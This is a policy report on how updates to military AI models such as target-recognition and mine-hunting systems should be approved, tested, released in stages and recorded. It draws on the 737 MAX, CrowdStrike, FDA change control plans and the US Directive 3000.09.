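Engineers can measure how much an update changes a model's answers. Let *e*₀ be the share of inputs that the approved version gets wrong, *e*₁ the share that the new version gets wrong, and *d* the share on which the two give different answers. Where they agree, the new version is wrong only if the old one was, so

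*e*₁ ≤ *e*₀ + *d*.

If Plover 1 is wrong on 1 percent of vehicles and the new version disagrees with it on 0.5 percent, the new version is wrong on at most 1.5 percent. Testers can measure the disagreement rate, *d*, by comparing the two versions' outputs, without labeling the images. Suppose the approval allows an error rate of 2 percent and the original tests support a rate below 1 percent. The update stays within the limit if *d* is below 1 percent, and 300 independent images without a disagreement would support that with 95 percent confidence.

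However, an average can hide the cases that matter most. If two versions disagree about 0.5 percent of 10,000 vehicles, that is 50 vehicles. If 100 of the vehicles are buses, all 50 disagreements could be about buses, or half the buses in the set. The limit therefore has to apply to each important class separately, and should be strictest for civilian vehicles. The comparison also holds only for the conditions in which the engineers collected the images, so they could not use desert footage to learn how the versions compare in the Arctic.

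Comparing each new version with the version that officials approved, rather than with the previous one, prevents small changes from adding up without a review. If each update changes 0.5 percent of answers compared with the version before it, ten updates can change up to 5 percent compared with the approved version, even though no single update is large enough to trigger a review.

A workable rule would count an update as material if it extends the operating envelope, or if it disagrees with the baseline in any important class by more than the margin left by the original tests. The directive contains no such rule, but the officials could write one into an approval.

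A very low threshold for new approval would overload the officials who review changes. If 30 types of weapon each received a monthly update and every update needed both senior reviews, the officials would face 720 reviews a year, or nearly three per working day. They would either stop reviewing updates closely or delay corrections that units need. The soldiers at Dhahran died while a corrected version of the Patriot software was in transit.

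### The warning from the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the organisation that makes a change also judges how large it is. Its engines were bigger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to make the nose rise when the wings met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). Boeing added a control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

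MCAS was originally designed to act only in high-speed manoeuvres. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high load factor, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests revealed poor handling near the stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the load-factor condition, so a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS. The system could also act again after the pilots had counteracted it.

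Boeing judged that the stronger version of MCAS was no more hazardous than the first and did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a revised safety assessment. *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (US Department of Transportation inspector general, 2020) found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had tested an unintended activation in a simulator, but *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) found that those tests did not reproduce a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other cockpit warnings. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people in total.

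The crashes had other causes, including pilots' lack of information about the function. But an FAA engineer who read the safety assessment would have seen a figure of 0.6 degrees when the aircraft could do 2.5. An audit against the approved baseline would have exposed this mismatch between documents and hardware, which was the same kind that investigators had found in the Atlas missiles sixty years earlier.

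Under the Pentagon's five grounds, the new MCAS was a change to the algorithms and arguably to the operating environment. That would not have helped if Boeing had also decided whether the difference was substantial. Someone outside the development team needs to make that decision, with a full description of the change. Even then, a retrained model is harder to judge than MCAS, because its design has no figure like 0.6 or 2.5 degrees that an outsider can read.

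### When a model change looks like a software update

The Pentagon buys much of its software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a 2020 procedure under which programs should deliver new capability to users at least once a year. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for software, including software in weapons. Frequent delivery suits programs whose engineers can tell which functions a change affects. A 2026 study of the pathway found that acquisition teams may treat material changes to a model as routine software updates.

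A corrected menu and a retrained recognition model both arrive as a new file with a higher version number, and both may pass the same automatic checks for crashes, security and compatibility. If the release form has no question about training data, targets or conditions of use, nothing prompts the team to ask whether the change is material, and the senior officials never hear of it.

Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027, would withhold some funds until the Pentagon reports on how it implements the pathway and revises it. Such a revision would be a good opportunity to add the missing question to the form.

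### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

Britain bases approval on a system's risk rather than on whether it is an autonomous weapon. *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, covers AI across the ministry, including systems that only advise people. Each main defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. Teams assess each project's risks, and the level of approval rises with the risk, from leaders within the organisation to ministers for the most serious cases.

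This closes the largest gap in the American directive. A model that recommends targets could need a minister's approval in Britain but would not need a senior review under the American Directive 3000.09. The British approach is weak in one respect, because the risk rating determines who reviews the project. A team that underestimates the risk of an update also sends it to a less senior official, who may be less likely to spot the mistake. Boeing made this kind of error when it judged that MCAS had become no more hazardous.

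The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states support it, but it is not legally binding. It calls for senior officials to oversee all military AI with high-consequence applications, not only weapons. For self-learning or continuously updating systems, it says states should ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", through processes such as monitoring. Directive 3000.09 uses almost the same words about safety features but requires verification and testing of each change. This difference matters when a system learns in service, because monitoring may reveal drift only after the altered model has made decisions. The declaration does not specify when a changed system needs a new approval.

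NATO's six principles for responsible use of AI, which allies adopted in 2021, call for systems to be tested within well-defined uses throughout their lives and certified under NATO or national procedures. Each ally decides in practice when a change is material. In 2024, India's defence ministry published a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, based on general principles such as reliability and transparency.

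Separate national decisions could cause trouble in a coalition. Suppose two allies fly Plover, and only one treats the rocket-launcher update as material. For several months, the two countries' Plovers would have different target lists over the same battlefield. A commander from a third country would need to know which version each ally was flying to keep friendly lorries out of danger.

### When an update needs a new legal review

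Weapons lawyers also have to decide when a changed weapon counts as a new one. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to the treaty to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the armed services intend to modify autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

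The article does not define "new". *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006) counts existing weapons as new if a state modifies them in a way that alters their function, or if it modifies them after they have passed a review. For a trained model, the practical question is whether an update undermines a fact the lawyers relied on.

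One such fact is how well the weapon can distinguish military targets from civilian objects. If the lawyers who reviewed Plover relied on tests with tanks, adding truck-mounted launchers as targets requires a new review, because those tests don't show whether Plover can tell a launcher from a civilian lorry. Compressing the model also requires a new review if it makes the model worse at recognising civilian vehicles. Training the model on extra desert images may not, if tests confirm that it doesn't misidentify civilian vehicles more often than before.

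Legal approval also depends on where commanders will use the weapon. Suppose Plover wrongly attacks one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it sees. Over empty desert, where it sees ten per flight, that means one wrongful attack in every 100 flights. Near a town, where it sees 500 per flight, it means one in every two. Lawyers who accepted the first rate might well reject the second. They can limit their approval to stated conditions, which gives the operating envelope legal force.

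Under proposals for iterative review, lawyers would take part from the design stage, review the weapon before fielding, and review it again after material changes or unexpected behaviour in service. Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023), in *The Utility of Weapons Reviews in Addressing Concerns Raised by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, are among the lawyers who consider reviews useful for autonomous weapons. Klonowska (2021), in *Article 36*, argues for extending reviews to AI systems that support decisions.

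The workload is an obvious difficulty. Many states have no established procedure for reviewing even conventional weapons, and a lawyer cannot assess a retrained model without test results and someone to explain them. Lawyers could reduce the burden by listing, in the first review, the facts their conclusion depends on, such as a maximum error rate for civilian vehicles. Engineers would check each update against the list and call the lawyers back only if an item no longer held. This arrangement works poorly for systems that keep learning in service, because their error rates can change between checks.

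### The revision and the defence bill in December 2026

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. No revised version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules. When the Pentagon changes the directive, an earlier law requires it to brief the defence committees on the reasons within 30 days.

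Congress could make the existing review harder to change by putting it into law, as the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill, finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the proposal would also add criteria for testing. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene or end an attack. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help reviewers judge whether an earlier approval still made sense. The office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

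Much of the proposal came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts came from the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on June 4. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into its draft. The text restricts autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

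The House committee's lighter draft gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues describe the Senate version as much more detailed, but note that it does not directly address the existing waiver. They suggest that a detailed law should expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit it. Writing the current review into law would not by itself settle what "substantially" means.

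Neither proposal had become law by December 8. A motion to take up the Senate bill failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). It needed 60 votes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing a bill that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's draft. Both chambers released new versions on December 8, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

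The new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes sections on a test and evaluation repository and an alternative testing pathway for designated programs. The Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government beyond that Friday, while the House was keeping the two separate. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final provisions on autonomous weapons could differ substantially from the committees' drafts. Until Congress passes a bill that includes the review, the review remains a Pentagon policy that the department can revise or waive.

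## How are model updates tested and released in stages?

An update that needs no approval from senior Pentagon officials can still make a model worse for some of the soldiers who rely on it. Engineers guard against this by testing and releasing updates in stages. They test the new version on cases the old one handled correctly, run both versions side by side, and give the new one to a few units before the rest. Someone has the authority to stop the release at every stage, and units keep the old version in case they need it again.

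### One update from trigger to full release

Take another fictional model, Wren 4, which sorts objects in drone video into military vehicles and everything else for an analyst to check. Its envelope covers one desert region, by day and at night. The enemy has started welding steel cages over its tanks as protection against drones, and analysts notice that Wren often misses them. The developers propose to retrain it, and the responsible officials agree that finding the same tanks under cages is not a material change. The result, Wren 5, has to pass seven stages:

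| Stage | What must be true to pass | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | The video comes from many places and hours, and two analysts agree on each label | Data manager |
| Retraining | The training set still includes the old images, which limits catastrophic forgetting | Lead engineer |
| Regression tests | Accuracy stays above a set threshold in every part of the envelope | Independent test team |
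| Simulation | No new failures appear in rare or dangerous scenes | Independent test team |
| Shadow running | On live video, Wren 5 corrects more errors than it adds, again in every part | Test team, analysts |
| Release to three units | No serious new failure occurs in an agreed number of flights | Any of the three commanders, release manager |
| Wider release | Each group of units reports no serious problem before the next group starts | Any unit commander, release manager |

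The data needs some civilian lorries with metal frames on top, or Wren 5 may learn that any frame means a tank.

The Pentagon already uses such decision points, called control gates, for software. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), the development team makes the early decisions, such as whether new code is ready to test. A product owner, who sets priorities with the users, decides whether to release and deploy it. Each programme's test strategy must state the criteria for each decision and who is responsible for it. The manual assigns regression testing to the software developer, with support from operational testers. That makes sense for tests that run many times a day, but a developer under pressure to deliver should not be the only judge of the results. An independent team therefore repeats Wren's tests on cases the developers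 have never seen.

Soldiers also need a defined part in the process. In December 2024, after almost two years of unofficial talks, a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts agreed on 22 recommendations for testing military AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarised them in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), and the organisation INHR published the full white paper, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*. The white paper calls for plans that set out how to update fielded models and what tactical units are responsible for. It also calls for new tests before every move to a different operational environment, and for ways to roll a system back. The recommendations are not binding on any government and include no thresholds, so each programme still has to choose its own thresholds.

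Testers can use simulation to create scenes that nobody has filmed, such as tanks fitted with cages in a dust storm. The results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the dust and cages, which is one reason CNAS (2025) urged the Pentagon to supply common, validated simulation tools instead of leaving each programme to build its own.

In shadow running, Wren 5 receives the same live video as Wren 4, but its answers go to a log and the analyst sees only those of Wren 4. Because Wren's answers are always yes or no, exactly one version is right whenever the two disagree. If they disagree on 800 of 10,000 objects, reviewers can find out which version is more accurate by examining only those 800, although they will not learn how many tanks both versions missed.

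A shadow test also cannot show how analysts will react to the new version. It works poorly for a model that steers a drone, because the old version controls the flight and the test cannot show what would have happened if the drone had followed the new version's commands. Small drones may not have enough computing power to run two models, in which case engineers can replay the recorded video through the new version at base.

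### A better average and a worse night

Suppose the regression tests for Wren 5 use 10,000 labelled cases. Wren 4 gets 92 percent right and Wren 5 gets 94 percent. The improvement looks different once testers separate the cases filmed at night in dust:

| | All 10,000 cases | 400 cases at night in dust | Other 9,600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained (only Wren 5 is right) | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| Lost (only Wren 4 is right) | 300 | 40 | 260 |
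| Net change | +200 | −30 | +230 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.0 points | −7.5 points | +2.4 points |

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether such differences could be luck. It ignores the cases that both versions got right or both got wrong, since those cannot show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each remaining case is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. With *b* gains and *c* losses, the test calculates

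*χ*² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which exceeds 3.84 by chance only about 5 percent of the time. For all cases it comes to 200²/800 = 50, and for night and dust to 30²/50 = 18. Fifty coin tosses would split as unevenly as 40 to 10 about once in 42,000 attempts. Both the overall improvement and the loss at night are therefore almost certainly real.

Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. Suppose accuracy at night in dust fell from 85 to 77.5 percent. The margin of error on that drop would be 5.4 points either way if testers gave each version a different set of 400 cases, but 3.4 points if both versions got the same 400.

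The loss has little effect on the overall score because only 4 percent of the test cases occur at night in dust. A unit in the field may have a very different mix. If more than about 24 percent of its cases occur in those conditions, the 7.5-point loss there outweighs the 2.4-point gain elsewhere, and the unit would be better off with Wren 4.

Each part of the envelope therefore needs its own threshold, and testers should require evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. Letting Wren 5 pass wherever McNemar's test finds no significant loss would make the conditions with the fewest tests the easiest to pass. With only 40 cases at night in dust, one gained and four lost, accuracy would fall by the same 7.5 points, but the statistic would be just 3²/5 = 1.8, which is not significant. If the versions disagreed as often as they did here but with equal gains and losses, it would take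 about 850 cases to rule out a fall of more than 2 points with 95 percent confidence. The margin should also reflect the harm each type of error could cause, since missing a few more tanks may be tolerable when marking more buses as military vehicles is not.

Separate thresholds make it harder for good updates to pass. If a harmless update has a 5 percent chance of failing any given part of a 20-part test, and the results are independent, it has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one part. Testers can repeat a failed part once with fresh cases, provided they wrote that rule down before seeing the results.

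Wren 5 fails at night in dust by any reasonable threshold. The developers can collect more night video and retrain it, or release it only for other conditions. They could also install both models and switch to Wren 4 at night in dust. Together the two would get 9,430 cases right, more than either version alone, but the drone would need a reliable way to measure dust, and the combination would be a new configuration that needs its own tests.

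### Training a model to keep its correct answers

Analysts learn from experience when they can trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that a more accurate update can make the person and the model perform worse together. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Wren 5 gets right 8,900 of the 9,200 that Wren 4 did, or 97 percent. At night in dust, if Wren 4 got 340 of the 400 right, Wren 5 gets only 300 of those 340 right, or 88 percent.

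Their remedy changes the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let *ℓᵢ* be the new model's error on training example *i*, and let *rᵢ* be 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 if it did not. Training then minimises

Σ *ℓᵢ* + *λ* Σ *rᵢℓᵢ*.

With *λ* = 1, an error on an example the old version got right counts double. A higher *λ* preserves more of the old version's correct answers but can reduce the overall improvement.

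Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021) took a related approach to image recognition in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They trained the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. This reduced the number of images that the old network classified correctly but the new one got wrong. Training the new network to imitate a group of networks reduced that number further without lowering accuracy.

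Some performance can still be lost with either method. Both work through the training data, so if only a few hundred of a million images show dust at night, mistakes on them barely affect the total error, even when they count double. Developers who know about the weakness can give those images even more weight, but they usually learn about it from regression tests, so those tests are still needed alongside the new training methods.

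### The CrowdStrike failure and the way back

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting intrusions. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

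CrowdStrike explained the cause in *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The file contained rules for spotting attacks. These rules could refer to 21 inputs, but the program that applied them received only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the last input, so the program never tried to read it. A new rule required a particular value, so the program tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed. An automatic check had missed the error because it was also written for 21 inputs.

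CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind, but it sent rule files to everyone at once because it classed them as content. A model's weights are also a data file that a program reads, so an army that stages only its program updates could make the same mistake with a model.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to one machine in a thousand and waited an hour, the fault would have crashed about 8,500 machines. The company later began releasing rule files in stages.

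The failure was easy to notice because the computers stopped working. A model that has become worse at night in dust keeps running, and a small first release may not reveal the problem. Suppose three units fly Wren 5 twice a day each for two weeks, and it makes a serious new mistake once in 500 flights. The chance of seeing at least one such mistake in those 84 flights is 1 − (499/500)⁸⁴, or about 15 percent. Raising the chance to 95 percent would take almost 1,500 flights, or about eight months. Staged release is therefore good at catching frequent failures and limiting their damage, but rare ones have to be found in regression tests and simulation, if at all. The first three units should also work in different conditions, because the release manager would learn nothing about the model's performance at night if all three flew only by day.

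CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet loaded it. Other machines kept crashing before they could download the correction, and technicians had to start many of them by hand in a restricted mode to delete the file.

A safer design for Wren would store both versions on the drone, with a small separate program that restores Wren 4 if Wren 5 fails to start. For less obvious failures, the release manager needs to set a rule in advance, such as returning to Wren 4 if the share of false alarms doubles over three days. Without such a rule, people who have worked on an update for months will find reasons to wait for more data.

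Rolling back also has drawbacks. Units that return to Wren 4 will start missing caged tanks again. If engineers have since changed the command system to use a new kind of output from Wren 5, Wren 4 may no longer work with it. An enemy with access to a drone might also try to reinstall an old version with a known weakness. Many devices block all older software for this reason, but this prevents legitimate rollback too. The drone should install an older version only with a fresh digital signature from the release manager.

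### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a series of updates to a medical device before the manufacturer builds them. It proposed this mechanism, called a predetermined change control plan, in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer describes its future changes in the plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

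The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. For Wren they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications:** Engineers may retrain Wren up to six times a year on new images of vehicle types already on its list. The targets, cameras and region stay the same.
- **Modification protocol:** The plan fixes the methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and release. It includes the threshold for every part of the envelope, which the officials approve before any results exist.
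- **Impact assessment:** Better detection of caged tanks is the expected benefit. The main risk is more false alarms on civilian lorries with metal frames, so the tests must include such lorries.

Wren 5 would fall within the description but fail the protocol because of its results in dust at night. The developers could not release it under the plan or relax the threshold themselves. In medicine, too, some changes need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

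Much of this would carry over to military systems. The most useful part is that officials set the pass criteria before anyone has an update to defend. Under the December 2024 edition of FDA's guidance, test data should also be independent of training data and generally come from different sites. Testing on such data would have exposed the failures in Liu and colleagues' radar experiments. Another rule prevents gradual drift. A manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a change plan must use the version that existed before any changes under the plan. The comparison suggested for Plover, against the approved version, serves the same purpose. Directive 3000.09 contains no procedure for change plans, but officials could make such a plan a condition of approval.

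A plan for updating a weapon can assume less than one for a medical device. A tumour does not change its appearance in response to a new detector, but an enemy who learns about Wren 5 may replace the cages with something else. Test thresholds for weapons therefore need an expiry date or a clause that suspends the plan when new countermeasures appear. Doctors can often confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy or by following the patient, but an army may never learn what was under a tarpaulin it bombed. The FDA is also a separate agency with legal power over manufacturers and can require them to report when a device does not work as intended under its plan, whereas the Pentagon would be approving its own plans.

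Some medical plans would be too permissive for weapons even with a good regulator. The FDA guidance covers software that updates its model automatically, but the experts' white paper warns, especially for lethal weapons, that learning during deployment can put a system into untested states and give attackers another way in. A weapons plan should cover retraining by engineers and exclude automatic updates. It should also exclude new target types and regions, because the evidence for the approval would not cover them.

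### The Navy's mine-hunting updates

The US Navy's mine-hunting program is a well-documented military example of fast retraining. Its underwater drones use sonar to look for mines, and a model trained on a sandy seabed may fail over rocks or debris. In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, hired five companies to speed up retraining under Project AMMO. DIU's *Arize Ai*, which describes one company's contribution, states that the pipeline must monitor fielded models, extract their data, retrain them quickly and prepare them for the drone's hardware. Engineers should then be able to validate and redeploy them.

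According to Verdict (2024), DIU says updates now take a few days instead of six months. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 of a similar drop, to less than a week, partly because the Navy could send models to drones when they surfaced instead of taking them out of the water.

The companies' figures are roughly consistent with this but measure different things. Domino's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* reports that deployment time fell from six months to six days, and retraining time from twelve months to six days. Latent AI, another of the five, claims an 18-fold reduction in update time, which would shorten six months to about ten days. The large reduction seems credible, though every figure comes from someone involved in the project.

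These figures cover the technical work. If the Navy added two weeks of shadow running and two weeks with a few units to the six days that Domino reports, an update would take 34 days, which is still 81 percent shorter than six months. A commander also needs to know how many mines the updated models find, and how many they miss that their predecessors found, but the figures do not show this. Sailors review the images that the drones send back, so a false alarm takes up their time. A missed mine is more dangerous, because an image that the model discards may never reach a sailor.

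Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the project was expanding beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, which Stone's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026) links to the search for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for the strait in a week instead of a year. He was illustrating what the technology could do and gave no results from the strait.

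Experience in other programmes suggests that retraining tools have not solved the underlying problem. UxSAI, an American programme for autonomy in unmanned systems, asked companies for better maritime models in September 2025. UxSAI's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025) states that computer vision "rarely performs as intended", and lists scarce training data, limited onboard hardware and wireless deployment as difficulties. Applied Intuition (2026) has since delivered equipment that lets the Navy collect more sensor data in the field.

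### New software between flights

The US Air Force has changed AI software even faster on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that it uses for research. In December 2022, AI agents flew the aircraft on 12 test flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory says engineers could switch from one team's algorithms to another's in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours. In 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight.

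Changes on that scale would be reckless without a strong safeguard around the AI. The X-62A has a safety trip system, and pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time. An official at the laboratory credited the trip system for the pace of testing. As in the Simplex architecture described earlier, the engineers could change the agent without changing the safeguard. They also increased the risk gradually, beginning with defensive manoeuvres and ending with nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

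The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 21 flights had been independent trials of one unchanged agent, that result would be compatible with needing the switch on up to 13 percent of flights. The software kept changing, so no single version flew all 21.

Later tests separated the safeguard from the agent more formally. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes 27 autonomous intercepts that used live data from an infrared sensor over eight flights. In a parallel project, engineers added another company's agent and stronger constraints to keep the AI within limits set by operators. The two projects took about three months.

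On February 24, 2026, the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft built by Anduril, flew a set of tests with Shield AI's software, then switched to Anduril's own in midair and repeated them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. The Air Force requires the software that keeps the aircraft flying safely to be separate from the software that carries out the mission, so that companies can update the mission software without compromising the flight software.

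This boundary protects the aircraft much better than it protects people on the ground. An updated agent can stay within every speed and altitude limit and still choose the wrong target. Replacing mission software quickly is reasonable on a test range, where a pilot can intervene and the targets are friendly aircraft playing the enemy. A fielded weapon would also need the regression tests and staged release.

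### Disconnected units and mixed versions

During wider release, some units cannot receive the update, such as a submarine or a platoon under radio silence, and others can receive it only slowly. A compressed vision model with 50 million weights takes up about 50 megabytes. A satellite link that carries one megabit per second can deliver it in about seven minutes, but a radio limited to 16 kilobits per second needs seven hours. A unit that cannot receive updates cannot receive a recall either, so it may be better for it to wait for a version with a longer record than to install one that headquarters might withdraw the next day.

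Releasing an update in stages leaves a force running mixed versions. If a drone running Wren 4 reports a lorry where one running Wren 5 reports a tank, the command post needs to know which version produced each report. Even when both report a tank, 80 percent confidence may not mean the same thing in both versions. Four connected systems with three versions each can form 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Allowing only two versions of each reduces this to 16, few enough to test. A single system can also mix old and new code dangerously. In Skeel's explanation of the Patriot failure, programmers had updated some of the time conversions but not others.

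One advantage of mixed versions is that they are somewhat less likely to share a mistake. The two Patriot batteries that misidentified the Hornet in 2003 may have shared one. An enemy trick that defeats one version may also fail against another. The benefit is limited because successive versions usually share most of their training data.

### Captured devices

The enemy collects crashed drones. Anyone who extracts Wren from one can test camouflage against the model thousands of times without risking a vehicle. With both versions, they can run the same images through each to see what the update changed. They would find that Wren 5 recognises caged tanks but is worse at night in dust.

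Encryption and automatic deletion make this harder, but an army that loses many drones should assume that the enemy will eventually obtain a working copy. It could keep the newest version for aircraft that rarely fly over enemy territory, but the most exposed units would then have an older model. Frequent updates also shorten the time in which the enemy can exploit a weakness it finds.

The update channel also needs protection. A drone should carry the key that verifies update signatures but not the key that creates them, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use it to forge updates. Headquarters also has to stop sending updates to lost drones, so units need to report losses promptly.

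### Learning from very few events

A hospital may use a diagnostic model on thousands of patients a month, but a mine-hunting drone can pass thousands of rocks without encountering a mine. Its operators would learn how often the model raises false alarms, but not how often it misses mines. Suppose operators confirm 12 mines in a year and the new model finds them all. By the formula used for Tern, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22 percent.

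Comparing versions is no easier. When the numbers are small, testers use the exact form of McNemar's test, which treats each disagreement between the versions as a coin toss. If the versions disagree about five mines and the new one is right every time, the probability of a split that one-sided in either direction by luck is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25 percent. Even if the new version is always right, it therefore takes at least six disagreements to meet the usual 5 percent standard. Two good versions rarely disagree, so it might take years to collect six disagreements about real mines.

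The experts' white paper says that armed forces may have few chances to collect data on military targets, and that enemies may prevent collection. It recommends supplementing operational data with synthetic data. The Navy can also lay dummy mines and test both versions of the model on them repeatedly. This can give testers hundreds of paired cases in a week, but only for types of mine that the Navy already knows how to copy.

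## What should the record of each model version contain?

When a force releases updates in stages, several versions of a model are in service at once, and each needs its own record. Commanders use the record to prove which version a drone was running. Operators may read half a page of it before a flight to find out which conditions the tests covered. Reviewers use it to see what changed since the last approval, and investigators may need every setting to reconstruct an accident.

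### A specimen record

Tern, the fictional model from earlier sections, marks vessels in video from a patrol drone. Suppose version 3.2 also scores each vessel from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles an attack boat (a small, fast, armed craft) and labels it an attack boat if the score reaches a set threshold. An operator checks every label. Because labelling is a new task, version 3.2 needed new tests and a new approval. The hash in the first row of its record is a code calculated from the contents of a file.

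| Entry | Tern 3.2 | Why the record needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and hash | Tern 3.2; hash of the weights begins 7c1e09ab | To check whether a given file is the approved one |
| Training data and origin | 180,000 images from Tern 3.1's training set; 32,000 new images of small boats from navy drones, each labelled by two analysts | To find gaps, and to trace bad images to the models that learned from them |
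| Code and settings | Training program 118; attack-boat threshold 0.80 | A new setting can change the output while the weights stay the same |
| Hardware | Mark 2 drone computer; weights stored in 8 bits | Compression or a different chip can change results |
| Envelope | As for Tern 3.1, plus labelling attack boats for an operator to check | To show commanders where the tests apply |
| Test results by condition | Fishing boats labelled as attack boats: 4 of 800 with the sun above 30 degrees, 12 of 400 with the sun at 10 to 30 degrees | An average would hide the weaker condition |
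| Known failures | Open wooden boats with people standing in them, seen against glare | To warn operators which labels to doubt |
| Approvals | Fleet safety board, October 3, for supervised use only | To show who accepted the risk, and on what terms |
| Differences from 3.1 | New labels; new images; disagrees with 3.1 on 0.3 percent of vessel marks | To help reviewers decide what to retest |
| Review date | 12 months after the tests, or at the first report of decoys | Old results may no longer describe the system in service |

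SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, even if the file is still named "Tern 3.2". Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But a hash cannot show how much two files differ. A retrained model and a harmless copy in another format will both fail to match the recorded hash, so engineers have to record a separate hash for each approved format.

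The record should include a hash of the model even if it also describes how the model was trained. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing warns that repeated training runs on the same inputs can produce different models. Engineers who repeated Tern 3.2's training exactly could therefore produce a model that nobody had tested.

The hardware entry matters because chips may add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make the order change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Differences inside a network are usually far smaller, but they can push a vessel's score across the 0.80 threshold if it is already very close.

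### After a wrong identification

One February afternoon, Tern labels a fishing boat as an attack boat. The operator accepts the label, and a patrol vessel opens fire and injures two fishermen.

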